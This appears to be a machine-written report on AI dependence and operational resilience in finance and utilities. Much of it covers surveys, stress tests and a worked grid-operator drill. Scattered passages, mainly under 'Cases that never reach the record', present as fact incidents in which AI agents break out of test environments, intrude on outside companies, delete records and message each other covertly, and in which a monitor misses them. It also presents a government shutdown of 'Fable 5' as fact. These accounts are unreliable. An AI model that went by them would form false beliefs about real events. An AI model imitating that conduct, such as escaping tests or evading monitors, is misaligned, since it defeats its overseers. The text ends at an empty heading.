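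The *Financial Times* reported in February 2026 that an interruption to an Amazon Web Services cloud service in December 2025 had followed changes made by Kiro, Amazon's coding agent. Amazon disputed this account and blamed user error, saying that someone had set the access permissions wrongly.

An outage can require both a human mistake and an agent's mistake, as when an engineer gives an agent too much access and the agent makes a damaging change. A company that records one cause for each outage will probably record "human error" and leave the agent out of its statistics. The same company might blame a faulty agent for a mistake that any tired engineer with those permissions could have made. To separate human error from agent faults, an investigator would need to know how often people with the same access make the same kind of change.

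### Attacks in which people used a model

The best-known case of hostile use is a spying campaign that Anthropic described in *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025). Anthropic attributed it to a Chinese state-backed group that used Claude against about thirty organisations, including financial institutions and government agencies, and broke into a few. Anthropic estimated that the attackers automated 80 to 90% of the operation, according to SoftwareSeni's company blog post *Inside Project Glasswing and the Geopolitical Fight Over Mythos 5 Access*.

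In a security commentary, mbgsec (2025) criticizes Anthropic for publishing no technical traces of the attack, such as code samples or network recordings, that other investigators could use to look for it in their own systems. mbgsec also asks why Chinese attackers who wanted secrecy would use an American company's model when Chinese ones were available. The first objection is more serious, because the attackers may simply have wanted the better tool. Anthropic can see how customers use Claude, so its claim that the attackers used the model is fairly strong. Its claims about who they were and how much of the work the model did are harder for others to check.

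There appears to be no well-documented case so far of attackers using a model to cut off power or water. Spies usually want a victim's systems to keep running, because an outage would prompt an investigation, so even a perfectly documented spying campaign would provide little evidence about blackouts. The print-management campaign of August 2026 reached far more organisations, but half of them were schools.

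That absence is weaker evidence of safety than it seems. Hugging Face, a technology company whose staff know AI well, could not identify the model that attacked it. A small water company might notice only that someone had got in. If the attackers ran an open-weight model on their own machines, no supplier would have a log to compare with the victim's. The company would report an ordinary intrusion, whether or not a model had been involved.

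In November 2026, a cyberattack breached an unclassified system at the CIA, during a month when AI was at the centre of public discussion about security. Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes*, report that it was not clear who was responsible. Until investigators say more, there is not enough evidence to classify the breach by whether the attackers used AI.

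### Losing access to a model

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public and gave Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, to selected partners in Project Glasswing. On the afternoon of 12 June, the US government ordered Anthropic to deny both models to all foreign nationals. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so it cut off all customers, including Americans, from both models the same day (Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026)). Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the Commerce Department's letter containing the order.

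The government acted after learning that Amazon researchers had bypassed some of Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic replied that several older models could find the same flaws. Customers that relied on Fable 5 had no part in causing the dispute and could not settle it themselves.

The government let some American organisations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls on both models on 30 June. Fable 5 came back worldwide on 1 July, after about 19 days. Bove's *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (2026) also reported this. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) said the company was still working with the government to restore Mythos 5 to its other partners.

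The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, waited much longer. Around 1 June, The Next Web reported that Anthropic had agreed to make ENISA the first EU institution in Project Glasswing. The European Commission did not confirm until 10 September that the agency had access to Mythos 5 (Newman, 2026, *Anthropic gives EU cybersecurity agency access to Mythos 5 AI model*), and Techzine reported that ENISA did not get the newer version, 5.1. US export controls were in force for 18 of the roughly 100 days between the first report and the confirmation, so they can't explain most of the delay.

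The ESRB's note of 7 July described Project Glasswing as effectively halted, but the controls had ended a week earlier. The note's broader warning, that EU institutions can't assume they will have access to future models, is better supported. The delay to ENISA's access after the controls ended is some of the best evidence for it.

The harm is much less certain than the dates. IO+, a small Dutch outlet, says the loss severely disrupted European research because many institutions had built the models into their work. That seems doubtful, since Fable 5 had been public for only three days. Anthropic's other models kept working throughout, so most customers had a fairly good substitute. By September, ENISA had access to OpenAI's cyber model as well.

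*Fable's Return and Fallout* calls this the first time a government's intervention had suspended general access to a model. It also reports that Anthropic restored the service with a new safeguard that blocked harmless requests more often during routine coding and passed them to an older model, Opus 4.8. An operator that had tested an important task on Fable 5 in early June would have had to retest it in July.

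The episode shows that a supplier may have to withdraw a model from everyone within hours. It provides almost no evidence of how a withdrawal would affect operators who had depended on the model for two years and no longer had staff who could do the model's work.

Ordinary technical faults can also make a model unavailable. On 11 November 2026, a Microsoft outage interrupted its AI assistant, Copilot, along with the Outlook email service and the Teams meeting software. An office that planned to email colleagues if Copilot failed would have lost both at once. Grantham-Philips and colleagues report that Microsoft said AI and agents did not cause the outage.

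### A comparison without AI

The most expensive failure of a shared component so far was a faulty update that the security company CrowdStrike sent its customers in July 2024. It did not involve an AI model. Microsoft estimated that the update crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. The ESRB describes the outage as the largest operational incident in history and cites estimates that it cost Fortune 500 companies alone more than $5 billion.

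CrowdStrike's customers had spent years building its software into their computers, and it had enough control over those computers to stop them from starting. Fable 5's customers had used the model for three days and could switch to another model in the same browser. The size of the harm depends more on these differences than on whether the component is a language model. If operators give an AI security agent the same reach and control over their machines, a bad update to it could do as much damage as CrowdStrike's did.

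CrowdStrike's customers could begin repairs as soon as they knew what had gone wrong, although engineers had to fix many computers by hand. Anthropic's customers, by contrast, had to wait for a government to reverse its decision.

### Seven outages in seven days

The outages of 11 to 17 November 2026 came so close together that many people suspected a common cause. The table gives the organisations' or officials' explanations, according to Grantham-Philips and colleagues and ABC News' *US officials say recent tech outages caused by push to fix vulnerabilities* (2026).

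| Date | Organisation | What it disrupted | Explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 November | Microsoft | Email, Teams and Copilot | A hidden defect in a network fix that Microsoft began installing in the summer |
| 13 November | Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) | All US departures, for more than four hours | Work to replace copper wire with fibre flooded an older system with data |
| 16 November | JPMorgan Chase | Payments, including some at other banks | A software bug |
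| 16 November | United Airlines | Departing flights | A system outage |
| 17 November | Apple | App Store, Apple Music and AppleCare | An internal update |
| 17 November | Marriott | Sign-ins to its website and app | A technical issue |
| 17 November | National Security Agency (NSA) | An internal network for classified information | Maintenance, later linked to urgent patching |

Jay Clayton, the US director of national intelligence, told Congress that these were separate outages linked to maintenance and technical changes, not a coordinated attack. Some experts found this plausible but incomplete. Vasant Dhar, a data scientist at New York University, told ABC News that "no one has fully explained anything" beyond saying that patches had caused outages.

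Only the NSA case has a publicly stated link to AI. According to Clayton, the agency was installing patches after an October alert about flaws in PHP, a programming language that runs many websites, and some systems did not come back up. AI had helped find the flaws. The NSA spoke of "scheduled routine maintenance", which does not quite match an urgent repair, though an agency could well install urgent patches during planned maintenance.

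If Clayton is right, the model did useful work, and the network stopped because people rushed their response to that work. This is an example of the ESRB's concern that faster patching causes outages. It does not quite fit any of the three routes to harm, because nobody attacked the NSA with a model, no AI agent misbehaved and the agency did not lose a model it needed.

Senator Mark Warner also blamed the rush to patch for the wider series of failures, but there is little evidence for that. The FAA's trouble began with new cables, and Microsoft has not said what its summer network fix was for. If the fix was a security repair, Warner's explanation would cover two of the seven outages instead of one.

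Chance is another possible explanation. The website Downdetector, which collects complaints about service outages, logged 6.4 million from the US in a week. But its research chief saw "a bit of a coincidence" and a falling trend in outages, according to *'The whole internet screams at once'* (Gioino, 2026).

How surprising seven outages in a week are depends on the usual rate. If outages on this scale happen independently and average one a week, the chance that a given year contains a week with seven or more is about 0.4%. If they average two a week, the chance is about 21%. A small disagreement about what counts as a major outage can therefore decide whether the cluster looks suspicious. Reporters were also more likely to notice smaller failures, such as Marriott's trouble with sign-ins, after the FAA grounded the country's flights, which would raise the count.

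The companies could answer much of the question by publishing whether each failed change was a security patch and, if so, who or what found the flaw. They have little reason to, since this might expose a weakness they are still fixing.

### Cases that never reach the record

The public record depends heavily on what organisations notice and then disclose, either by choice or because reporting rules require it. Anthropic could reach only two of the companies that its models had broken into in the first three incidents, and neither had detected anything. Those companies might never have known without the search that Anthropic began after OpenAI's announcement.

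Anthropic's first scan, which relied on an AI agent, missed the January 2026 case. The company found it in August while collecting transcripts for METR. It then searched about 481 million transcripts, had Claude examine the 9.2 million that looked most relevant, and found nothing else as serious. By the end of July, OpenAI had also found that its models had affected more outside organisations than it first reported, according to ThaiCERT's *OpenAI Discloses Additional Details on AI Model Test Escape* (2026).

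Early accounts can also understate the damage in cases already public. Anthropic's July report on Opus 4.7 described stolen credentials and access to a database with several hundred rows of production data. The September account added that the model had deleted records. An incident list compiled in early August would have been wrong about both the number of cases and the harm.

Near misses are even more easily left out of the record. In late May, a team at OpenAI noticed agents leaving messages for one another and reaching the internet without permission. The managers who dealt with the Artifactory outage in July didn't know how significant this behavior was. They had the server rebuilt, which happened to erase the messages, and let the tests resume. Within days the agents had found new ways to communicate and get online. If they hadn't, the May warning would probably never have become public.

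Automatic monitoring would catch some near misses, depending on the type of monitor. When Anthropic checked whether its newer monitors would have detected the incidents, its live monitors reliably caught this kind of behaviour. Another type, which reads a model's written reasoning afterwards, would have missed the Mythos 5 case, the incident that worried Anthropic most, because the reasoning led the monitor to classify the whole environment as simulated.

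These accounts barely mention power and water. In *Load-Bearing*, a Carnegie Endowment study, Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026) point out that a failed model at a bank might send an unneeded fraud alert, while a failed control system at a utility could cut off power or water. In the best-documented cases, the developers had complete transcripts of what their agents did. Without such transcripts, a utility might be unable to tell whether a pump stopped because an agent gave a bad command or because a sensor failed.

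The record also seldom includes the uses that went well, and nobody can calculate an incident rate without them. In Anthropic's first search, six runs out of 141,006 ended in an intrusion, or about one in 23,500. But when Anthropic recreated the circumstances of the Mythos 5 incident, using an exercise that couldn't be solved within its permitted limits, the model took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time. Two newer models did so about 30% of the time. These figures are all reasonable, but they measure different things. To know which is closer to its own risk, a utility would have to count how often its agents face a task they can't complete by permitted means, including the times when they stop.

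## Surveys and registers of who depends on which model

Regulators use surveys and registers to ask operators which models they use, and judge from the answers how many would be in trouble if one model failed. They need to ask because an inspector who visits each of five water companies separately can't see what they share. Incident investigations work in the other direction, starting with a failure and tracing it back to the model.

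Besides knowing which model an operator uses, an official needs to know how much harm a stoppage would do, how soon the operator could replace the model, and which companies the operator's supplier relies on. For example, if a hospital uses a model to sort its scans, its radiologists can do the work by hand for two days, and moving to another model takes three weeks, the hospital has a gap of 19 days. A hospital that uses the model just as much but can sort scans by hand for a month has no gap.

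Adoption figures are a very poor measure of dependence. The European Banking Authority's *Nearly all EU banks use AI, tokenisation is gaining momentum* (2026) reports that 99% of banks in the EU and its close partner countries use AI, up 26 percentage points since 2023. A bank that drafts emails with a chatbot and a bank that screens every payment with a model both count towards the 99%.

### The British survey

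The Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026) gives more detailed figures. The Bank and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates how financial firms behave, published the survey on 26 October. DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026) reports that 196 firms responded and that 105 of them completed the full version, which had detailed questions about AI agents.

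Of those 105 firms, 80% had deployed agents and another 14% planned to within a year. Most used them to support human decisions, but 46% had agents that could act within set rules, and 22% had agents that needed a person's approval for certain actions. Only 2%, or about two firms, had given agents broad autonomy. No more than 9% used agents for sensitive jobs such as making trades or starting payments, or planned to within a year.

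The 2% figure offers some reassurance that few agents can act far beyond their task. It is much less reassuring about dependence, because a bank can come to rely on an agent that only gives advice. Coding agents, which were also among the most common types, may write payment software even if they can't start payments themselves.

The survey also covers how important each AI system is and who supplies it. In the previous edition, the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024), firms rated a system's "materiality" by its impact, such as the number of customers affected or the possible effect on the firm's solvency. The table compares the two editions, using figures from DIGIT and from Wraight (2026), *Third-party AI reaches 53% of high-materiality systems at UK financial firms*. The last row is calculated from the others.

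| Measure | 2024 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Firms that responded | 118 | 196 |
| Share of AI systems with high materiality | 16% | 7% |
| Third parties' share of all AI systems | 33% | 39% |
| Third parties' share of high-materiality systems | 35% | 53% |
| Third parties' share of the remaining systems | 33% | 38% |

Wraight reports that the number of high-materiality systems rose, even though their share of all systems fell from 16% to 7%. The total must therefore have grown at least 2.3-fold, mostly through the addition of minor systems. Some of that growth probably comes from the larger sample. The regulators caution that changes in who answered and what the survey covered limit direct comparisons.

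The change in the last two rows is more worrying. In 2024, firms bought in their most important systems about as often as their other systems, but by 2026 they bought in the important ones considerably more often. A few large firms could have produced this shift, because the ten with the most systems accounted for 43% of the total, while almost half of firms reported ten or fewer. The 53% therefore describes a typical firm poorly, but the largest banks' choices matter most to the financial system.

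Firms know much less about the systems they buy than about those they build. Wraight reports that 24% of respondents had deep knowledge of third-party systems, compared with 77% for systems they had built themselves, and that 81% relied on suppliers' assurances and contracts. A supplier may promise that its service will almost never stop, and may pay compensation when it does, but neither helps a bank find out how many other banks would lose the service at the same time.

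The three largest cloud and computing suppliers accounted for 79% of the relationships that firms reported, which doesn't mean that 79% of firms use these three. The 2024 survey's figure for cloud was 73%, but that was a share of the providers firms named when asked for their top three, so the difference is weak evidence of a rise. A cloud contract also doesn't show which model a firm runs on the cloud.

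### Which models financial firms use

For the models themselves, the best source is the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *The 2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report*, published in April 2026. It draws on a survey of 352 financial firms and 276 AI vendors and regulators, conducted between October 2025 and January 2026. Of the 342 financial firms that answered the question about models, 76% used OpenAI's models, 57% Google's and 35% Anthropic's.

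These percentages add up to more than 100 because firms could choose several providers. Across the ten providers in the main comparison, the 342 firms made 896 selections, or about 2.6 each. OpenAI's 261 users are 76% of the firms but account for 29% of the selections. A supplier can therefore look dominant or just large depending on which total the researcher divides by, and the Cambridge percentages can't be compared with the British figure of 79% for cloud.

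A survey that records only which model providers a bank uses can't show whether the bank has a backup. If the bank can send the same customer questions to either of two models, one can replace the other during an outage. If it answers customers with one model and checks contracts with the other, it has no backup for either job and is exposed to two suppliers' outages instead of one. The survey answers would be the same in both cases.

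The sample also affects how far the 76% applies to banks a country can't do without. Firms volunteered for the survey, and those keen on AI may have been more likely to do so. More than a third had 50 employees or fewer. OpenAI's share was 85% among fintechs, the newer technology-based firms, but 64% among traditional institutions. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance expected the shares to have changed since the survey closed in January, several months before Anthropic released Fable 5.

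### Three vendors, one model

A firm may not know every model it depends on. In a section of the Cambridge report, economists at the BIS divide the AI supply chain into five layers: hardware, cloud services, training data, foundation models (general-purpose models that other companies adapt) and the applications that people use. An operator usually signs a contract for an application and may never deal with the companies behind it.

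Suppose a water company, a hospital and a grid operator each buy an AI product, and a researcher asks them to name their supplier.

| Operator | Vendor it names | Model inside the product | Cloud that runs it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Water company | A | M | X |
| Hospital | B | M | Y |
| Grid operator | C | M | X |

The three vendors the researcher records all use models from one supplier, so listing them with a third of the market each makes the market look more competitive than it is.

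Model M is a common cause of failure, like the model the five water companies shared, but here the operators do not know that they share a model.

How many of the three products stop depends on which layer has the problem. A bug in vendor A's software stops only the water company's product. An outage at cloud X stops two. If the developer of model M has to withdraw it from everyone, as Anthropic did with Fable 5, all three stop. Switching vendor C to a different model would protect the grid operator from that withdrawal but not from an outage at cloud X.

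The Cambridge figures suggest that such overlaps are common in finance. The totals imply that about 100 of the 143 AI vendors that answered the question used OpenAI's models. If each vendor in the example had a 70% chance of using OpenAI, all three would do so about a third of the time. This is only a rough guide, because a vendor may use a model somewhere in the company without its product depending on it. Still, some financial firms that didn't name OpenAI probably use its models through a vendor.

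The British and Cambridge surveys cover finance, so their percentages shouldn't be applied to water or health. A large bank has staff who build AI systems and can describe them, but a small water company might get its first model in an update to monitoring software it bought years ago. If a researcher asked, the company would truthfully say it had never bought an AI product. For such operators, researchers would probably learn more by asking the vendors.

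### The EU register

Firms can ignore a survey, but Article 28 of the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) requires each financial firm to keep a register of its contracts for technology services and mark those that support a critical or important function. The law has applied since January 2025. National supervisors collect the registers and pass them to the EU's three financial supervisory authorities, which combine them to find suppliers that many firms share.

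For important functions, the European Commission's templates require a firm to state how hard the supplier would be to replace, whether the firm has a plan for leaving that supplier, and what would happen if the service stopped. The firm also has to list the chain of subcontractors, with the direct supplier at rank 1, that company's own supplier at rank 2, and so on.

If the three operators in the example were banks, and each used its product for an important function, all three should list the developer of model M at rank 2. Officials could then match the entries and find the shared supplier, which no bank could do alone. The register can therefore be used to answer more of the hospital's four questions than either survey.

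A register can still miss suppliers further down the chain. A bank has to list subcontractors only for important functions, and then only those that underpin the service or a material part of it, so how far down the list goes depends on the bank's own judgement. The bank also needs the vendor to disclose the chain. If a vendor treats its choice of model as a trade secret, or changes models after the bank files its return, the register may not show a shared supplier.

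The templates also identify companies and types of service, but have no separate entry for a model or its version. Two banks that both list Microsoft might be buying the same model or only the same email service. Even a correct entry for Anthropic wouldn't have shown that an older model was handling some of the requests sent to Fable 5.

Registers can also miss open-weight models, because a bank that downloads one and runs it on its own computers may have no service contract to register. If thirty banks do this with the same model, no supplier can cut them all off, but they could all make the same mistake at the same time.

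The gaps will matter more if supervisors use the register to decide which AI companies to oversee. Business Quarter's *European regulators consider direct AI supervision* (2026) reports that officials at a meeting in Paris on 2 December expected this oversight to reach specialist AI developers. Most regulators elsewhere have less information. In the Cambridge survey, only 18% collected data on firms' dependence on outside AI suppliers, and nearly half had no plans to start within two years.

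### From dependence to failure

Even a complete register would not show whether losing a model would stop a service. For example, two banks might have identical entries describing their fraud-screening models as critical and hard to replace, even though only one still has staff who could check the riskiest payments by hand.

Each firm may also be right that it could replace its supplier, even if all the firms could not do so at once. Suppose a supplier handles 60% of a country's demand for AI models, and each of its customers reports that it could move to a rival within a day. If the supplier failed, its rivals would have to increase their output by 150% overnight to serve them all. The first few customers to switch would get service, and the others would have to wait. Officials could find this problem from a register only if they compared the firms' backup plans with the rivals' spare capacity.

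Materiality ratings have a similar limit, because firms rate the impact on themselves. A payments company could rate a small screening tool as minor because the tool brings in little revenue, even if thousands of shops can't take cards when it stops working.

The Bank of England concluded in its *Financial Stability Report* (November 2026) that AI was deepening the connections between financial firms through shared technologies and providers. The surveys support the point about shared providers fairly well. They don't measure how much disruption this dependence would cause, and respondents' opinions are weak evidence of it. Among British respondents, 40% rated dependence on critical third parties a high or severe concern at present, and 63% did so for the next one to three years.

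*Third parties cause third of ICT failures, Dora report shows* (Walker, 2026) covers the first annual report on technology incidents under DORA, which attributes a third of failures to outside suppliers. That large share doesn't show that suppliers are less reliable than a firm's own staff. If suppliers ran half of the firms' technology and caused a third of the failures, their systems would fail half as often as the ones the firms ran themselves. Suppliers could still be the greater danger to the financial system if each of their failures hit fifty firms and each in-house failure hit one.

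## Scenarios, stress tests and the assessment of a single deployment

Once officials know which operators share a model, they have to work out what would happen if it failed. They have few real failures to learn from, so they use scenarios, which are invented courses of events for tracing consequences. A forecast differs from a scenario in that its author says how likely the events are and can turn out to be wrong. A stress test is a scenario with a pass mark.

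A hospital that uses a model to sort its scans could forecast a 5% chance that the model will be down for a week next year. It could also build a scenario that starts by assuming this outage happens. The scenario becomes a stress test if the hospital must still read every urgent scan within a day, because the hospital can then pass or fail.

### Invented crises

The ESRB's July note ends with three scenarios about the EU financial system, in order of severity. The ESRB gives them no probabilities and warns readers not to treat them as predictions.

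In the mildest scenario, criminals use frontier models to rob small banks, crypto companies and other firms outside the banking system. Most victims absorb their losses, although some crypto companies go bankrupt and the authorities have to take over one failing bank. The attacks are unconnected, but the harm spreads when customers of small banks fear that theirs will be next and move their deposits to larger banks. Rating agencies then downgrade the small banks, which raises their borrowing costs and drives more money away.

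The next scenario involves spying. A few states keep the best models to themselves, and within three months their intelligence services have lasting access to most large EU banks and financial authorities. Every service keeps running, so these banks would pass a stress test that checked only whether payments still worked. The banks notice anomalies but generally dismiss them as noise. Stolen plans help foreign competitors win tenders and market share.

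In the most severe scenario, a hostile state obtains a model that is likely to leak within months. Intelligence analysts expect the state to attack the defence industry, energy and water, but it breaks into payment, clearing and settlement systems. It attacks early because it fears losing its secret. It also spreads false stories to frighten the public and leaks the model so that criminals and activists can join in. The backup arrangements can't absorb so many failures at once, and the damage becomes systemic.

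All three scenarios begin with an attacker, so they cover only one of the three routes to harm. They leave out an agent that exceeds its task and a supplier that withdraws a model. They also assume that EU institutions can't get comparable models for defence. That assumption looked reasonable in early summer, but ENISA had access to Mythos 5 by September.

In July the Bank of England built its own three scenarios around how much the models improve, how soon attackers get them and how quickly firms adapt, rather than around the attackers themselves. In the best case, firms keep their backlog of unfixed flaws stable, but constant patching strains them and they come to rely on a handful of AI suppliers to keep up. In the worst case, the backlog grows until attackers can use the same flaw at several firms at once, and shared suppliers can't help all their customers at the same time.

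The middle case may be the most useful for planning. In it, large firms defend themselves well, but trouble at a smaller shared supplier, or in energy or telecoms, still disrupts several of them at once. Even without an attack, a supplier might shut down its service as a precaution, as N-able did in November.

### What British officials are testing

In January 2026, the House of Commons Treasury Committee asked the Bank of England and the FCA to run AI-specific stress tests to prepare firms for market shocks caused by AI. It accused the Bank of a "wait and see" approach. The Bank's deputy governor for financial stability rejected that description in a letter dated 1 April, *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services* (Breeden, 2026). Breeden agreed that stress tests were valuable and described two pieces of work under way, but gave no results.

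The Bank of England is studying AI risks to the financial system in two ways. It is analysing how AI investment and adoption could affect the economy and financial markets, and it is using simulations to study "herding", in which many firms' AI agents trade the same way at the same time and make a fall in prices worse. Reuters' *Bank of England says it is testing AI risks to financial system* (2026) reported on this work when MPs published a letter about it. The work tests ideas rather than any particular bank's ability to cope.

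A herding simulation tests whether agents would sell together and deepen a fall in prices. Suppose ten funds hold the same asset, and each fund that sells lowers the price by one percentage point. If all ten use agents that sell once the price has fallen 3%, a 3% fall triggers ten sales and becomes a 13% fall. If the agents instead sell at 3%, 5%, 7% and so on, the first sale takes the fall to 4% and nobody else sells. The Bank wants to know when real agents would sell together, as in the first case, and may also study whether giving them different objectives would make that less likely.

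The Bank's Financial Policy Committee (FPC), which watches for risks to the whole financial system, became more worried during the autumn. *Bailey calls for AI kill switch ahead of regulation* (Popowicz, 2026) reports that in September the committee thought technology was increasing the risks to financial stability and making them more intertwined. In November, the Bank of England reported the committee's view that recent incidents had shown how hard it is to control AI agents, both individually and in groups. *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (Business Quarter, 2026) reports that the committee also considered what happens when many agents respond to similar information.

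Tests of firms and authorities are now following. Business Quarter's *Bank plans frontier AI stress test* (2026) reports that the Bank of England will add a frontier AI scenario to its 2027 operational resilience stress test. Claims Journal's *Bank of England Considers Stress Testing AI's Effect on the Financial Sector* (2026) reports that the Bank is also considering AI-caused turmoil as one option for its next system-wide scenario, but had not decided by October.

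| Exercise | Part that involves AI | Timing |
|---|---|---|
| Simulations of trading agents | Whether agents sell together | Under way in April 2026 |
| System-wide exercise on private markets | AI companies lose value and AI development slows, as part of a deep recession | Ends in 2027 |
| Industry simulation of a cloud failure | A global cloud provider, on which AI services may also run, has an outage | October 2026 |
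| Exercise for financial authorities | Several incidents involving frontier AI happen at once | December 2026 |
| Operational resilience stress test | Firms face a frontier AI scenario and have to restore their services | 2027 |

The cloud simulation comes closest to testing the loss of a model, but it doesn't cover a developer having to withdraw one, as Anthropic did with Fable 5.

Many banks have done little testing of their own. KPMG (2026), a consultancy, reports that more than nine in ten banking executives thought they could withstand a large AI disruption. Around half had run only one scenario test for it, and more than a quarter had run none. If the same executives answered both questions, at least 15% were confident without having run such a test.

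None of the exercises in the table tests a power, water or telecoms company. This gap also matters to banks. In *Letter from the Governor to Dame Meg Hillier*, Bailey (2026) told the Treasury Committee that the financial system depends on energy and telecoms, and that the resilience of those sectors matters more to finance if AI shortens the time between finding a flaw and causing an outage.

### Criteria for a physical service

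Thapa and colleagues offer a way to assess AI in such services. They propose five criteria for judging whether a safeguard that works in a laboratory would also work in a plant that can't stop:

- **Time from detection to containment.** The clock starts when the AI first behaves unsafely and stops when someone has confirmed that the danger is under control. It includes the minutes that staff spend deciding whether to believe an alarm and finding someone to approve a response.
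- **Interpretability.** An explanation has to help an engineer decide quickly whether to follow the advice, override it or go back to manual work.
- **Robustness to attack.** The system has to stay safe when several kinds of attack happen together, such as a false document and a flood of alarms.
- **Supply-chain risk.** The operator has to know where each model, document and update came from, and be able to remove it quickly.
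- **Incident response.** Staff have to preserve evidence of what the AI read and recommended while they keep the service running without it.

The criteria contain no numerical pass marks, so an operator or regulator has to set them. Thapa and colleagues also recommend "bounded deployment" as the default wherever a mistake would be dangerous or irreversible. This means limiting what an AI system may do, what it can connect to and how far a mistake can spread. For example, an assistant could be allowed to read sensor data and recommend opening a switch, but have no means of opening it. A person would have to approve the action, and engineers would be able to undo it quickly.

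### Assessing an electricity operator's assistant

To illustrate how risks combine, Thapa and colleagues describe a company that runs high-voltage power lines and buys an AI assistant from a vendor. The assistant sorts incidents, plans maintenance and advises engineers during faults. It draws on manuals, incident tickets, vendor notices and notes on the network's layout. An attacker tampers with one of its sources or with an update, and the assistant recommends an action that looks correct but is unsafe. An engineer who is short of time and tired of alarms follows the advice.

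The example has no numbers, so the figures that follow are invented. The operator starts by listing what the assistant does, what staff would do without it, and how long each function could go wrong or be missing before causing serious harm.

| Function | What staff would do without the assistant | Longest tolerable disruption |
|---|---|---|
| Planning maintenance | Follow the existing schedule | 7 days |
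| Sorting incidents | Read every alarm themselves, with one extra person on shift | 4 hours |
| Advising on switching during a fault | Use written procedures | 15 minutes |

The last limit is short because, in this example, the neighbouring lines can carry a faulty line's load for only 15 minutes before they overheat and disconnect.

To test the loss of the model, the operator cuts off the assistant during a simulated fault. Engineers notice after one minute and take six more to find the right procedure and begin work, so they pass with eight minutes to spare. They also pass on incidents, because the extra person arrives within two hours. But customers lost Fable 5 for about 19 days, and the maintenance schedule covers only seven. Unless the planners can still write a schedule themselves, the operator fails on maintenance planning, which had seemed the least urgent function.

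**Plausible wrong advice.** The operator next has the assistant recommend a switching action that would overload a neighbouring line. The test has to take place in a simulator, and the engineers shouldn't know which recommendation is wrong. Suppose an engineer follows it, and staff take 6 minutes to detect the problem, 5 to decide what to do and 8 to isolate it, which includes reversing the switching action and disconnecting the assistant. The operator fails because the total of 19 minutes is 4 over the limit.

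| Change | Detection | Decision | Isolation | Total | Result against 15 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6 | 5 | 8 | 19 | Fails |
| Alarm system works twice as fast | 3 | 5 | 8 | 16 | Fails |
| Engineer on duty may act without a manager's approval | 6 | 1 | 8 | 15 | Passes with no margin |
| Engineers prepare the reversal and cut-off in advance | 6 | 5 | 3 | 14 | Passes |
| Both of the last two changes | 6 | 1 | 3 | 10 | Passes |

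Buying an alarm system that is twice as fast isn't enough. Letting the engineer on duty act alone saves more time and costs almost nothing, but an engineer who mistakes good advice for bad might reverse a necessary action.

A total of 14 minutes in one drill doesn't show that the operator would reliably stay within the limit. If totals are normally distributed with a mean of 14 minutes and a standard deviation of 3, the operator would exceed the limit in about 37% of drills. With a mean of 10 minutes, that falls to about 5%. The drill should also include the kind of combined attack that Thapa and colleagues consider. If a flood of false alarms doubles the detection time from 6 minutes to 12, the version with both changes takes 16 minutes and exceeds the limit.

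Bounded deployment can avoid this race in most cases. Before anyone acts on the assistant's advice, a separate program could calculate the load on every line and block any action that would overload one. If it blocks 95% of unsafe recommendations, the 15-minute limit matters only for the other 5%. The program must get its network data from a source other than the assistant's notes, because false information in those notes could otherwise affect both the advice and the check.

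Good explanations can help engineers check an AI assistant's recommendations. An engineer can check "open switch 14, because the manual recommends it for this fault" only by finding the manual. If the assistant also displays the manual's date and the expected load on the neighbouring line, the engineer can compare that load with the control-room instruments in seconds.

**A compromised update.** For the last test, the operator installs an update that gives bad advice in one of every 200 situations. A digital signature proves that the update came from the vendor but not that it is safe, and an attacker inside the vendor's systems could sign a harmful one. The operator therefore runs the new version alongside the old one and compares their advice, without letting staff act on the new version's. With 100 randomly chosen situations, the operator has about a 39% chance of catching the problem.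 It needs about 600 for a 95% chance. Even then, the test might miss bad advice that an attacker had designed to appear only during a rare type of fault.

If the harmful version gets through, engineers have to restore the previous version and find every decision that relied on the harmful one. Other software may have copied the bad advice into next month's maintenance plan, where it would remain after the assistant was removed. If the attacker changed a manual instead of the model, restoring the old model wouldn't help, because it would read the same manual. The operator passes this test only if it keeps clean copies of the model and the manuals, and a record of which documents the assistant used for each recommendation.

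### When several operators fail together

Suppose five neighbouring grid operators use the same assistant, and each passes all these tests. Each plans to cope with losing it by running its lines more cautiously and drawing 300 megawatts from its neighbours. Every operator has 100 megawatts to spare. If one loses the assistant, the other four can supply 400 megawatts, which is enough. If two lose it on the same day, they need 600 megawatts and the other three have only 300.

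Together, these plans count the same spare capacity several times, as do the plans of firms that all expect to switch to the same rival AI suppliers. To find this flaw, a regulator has to test the five plans on the same day. It needs to know what help each operator expects from the others, as well as which supplier they share.

Help from the vendor can run short in the same way. If its engineers can restore only one customer at a time and each takes half a day, an operator that fails alone waits half a day, but if all five need help, the last waits two and a half days. An operator that can manage for two days would therefore pass its own assessment, which considers only its own failure, but fail the regulator's, which considers all five failing together.

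The regulator also needs reports from all five operators while an incident is happening. An operator that sees one strange recommendation may dismiss it, as the banks in the ESRB's spying scenario dismissed their anomalies. If each operator got a strange recommendation by chance on one day in 30, all five would get one on the same day only about once in 24 million days. Five reports on one day would therefore be very strong evidence of a shared cause.

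Acting on that evidence is harder, because if the regulator tells all five operators to disconnect the assistant, it protects them from wrong advice but causes the simultaneous loss that their plans can't handle. Popowicz reports that Bailey called in September for an AI "kill switch", which would have the same drawback if it stopped a shared model everywhere. The regulator might do better to disconnect the operators in turn, or to have all five stop taking switching advice but keep the less dangerous functions.

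Financial officials are considering a different remedy. In his letter to the Treasury Committee, Bailey mentions a "stand-in facility" that could provide a minimum level of an important service during a crisis, and the ability to rebuild a system from nothing in an isolated environment. The grid equivalent might be a shared team of engineers who can plan switching by hand. That team would have to be large enough to help all five operators on the same day.

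### Whether anyone can estimate the probabilities

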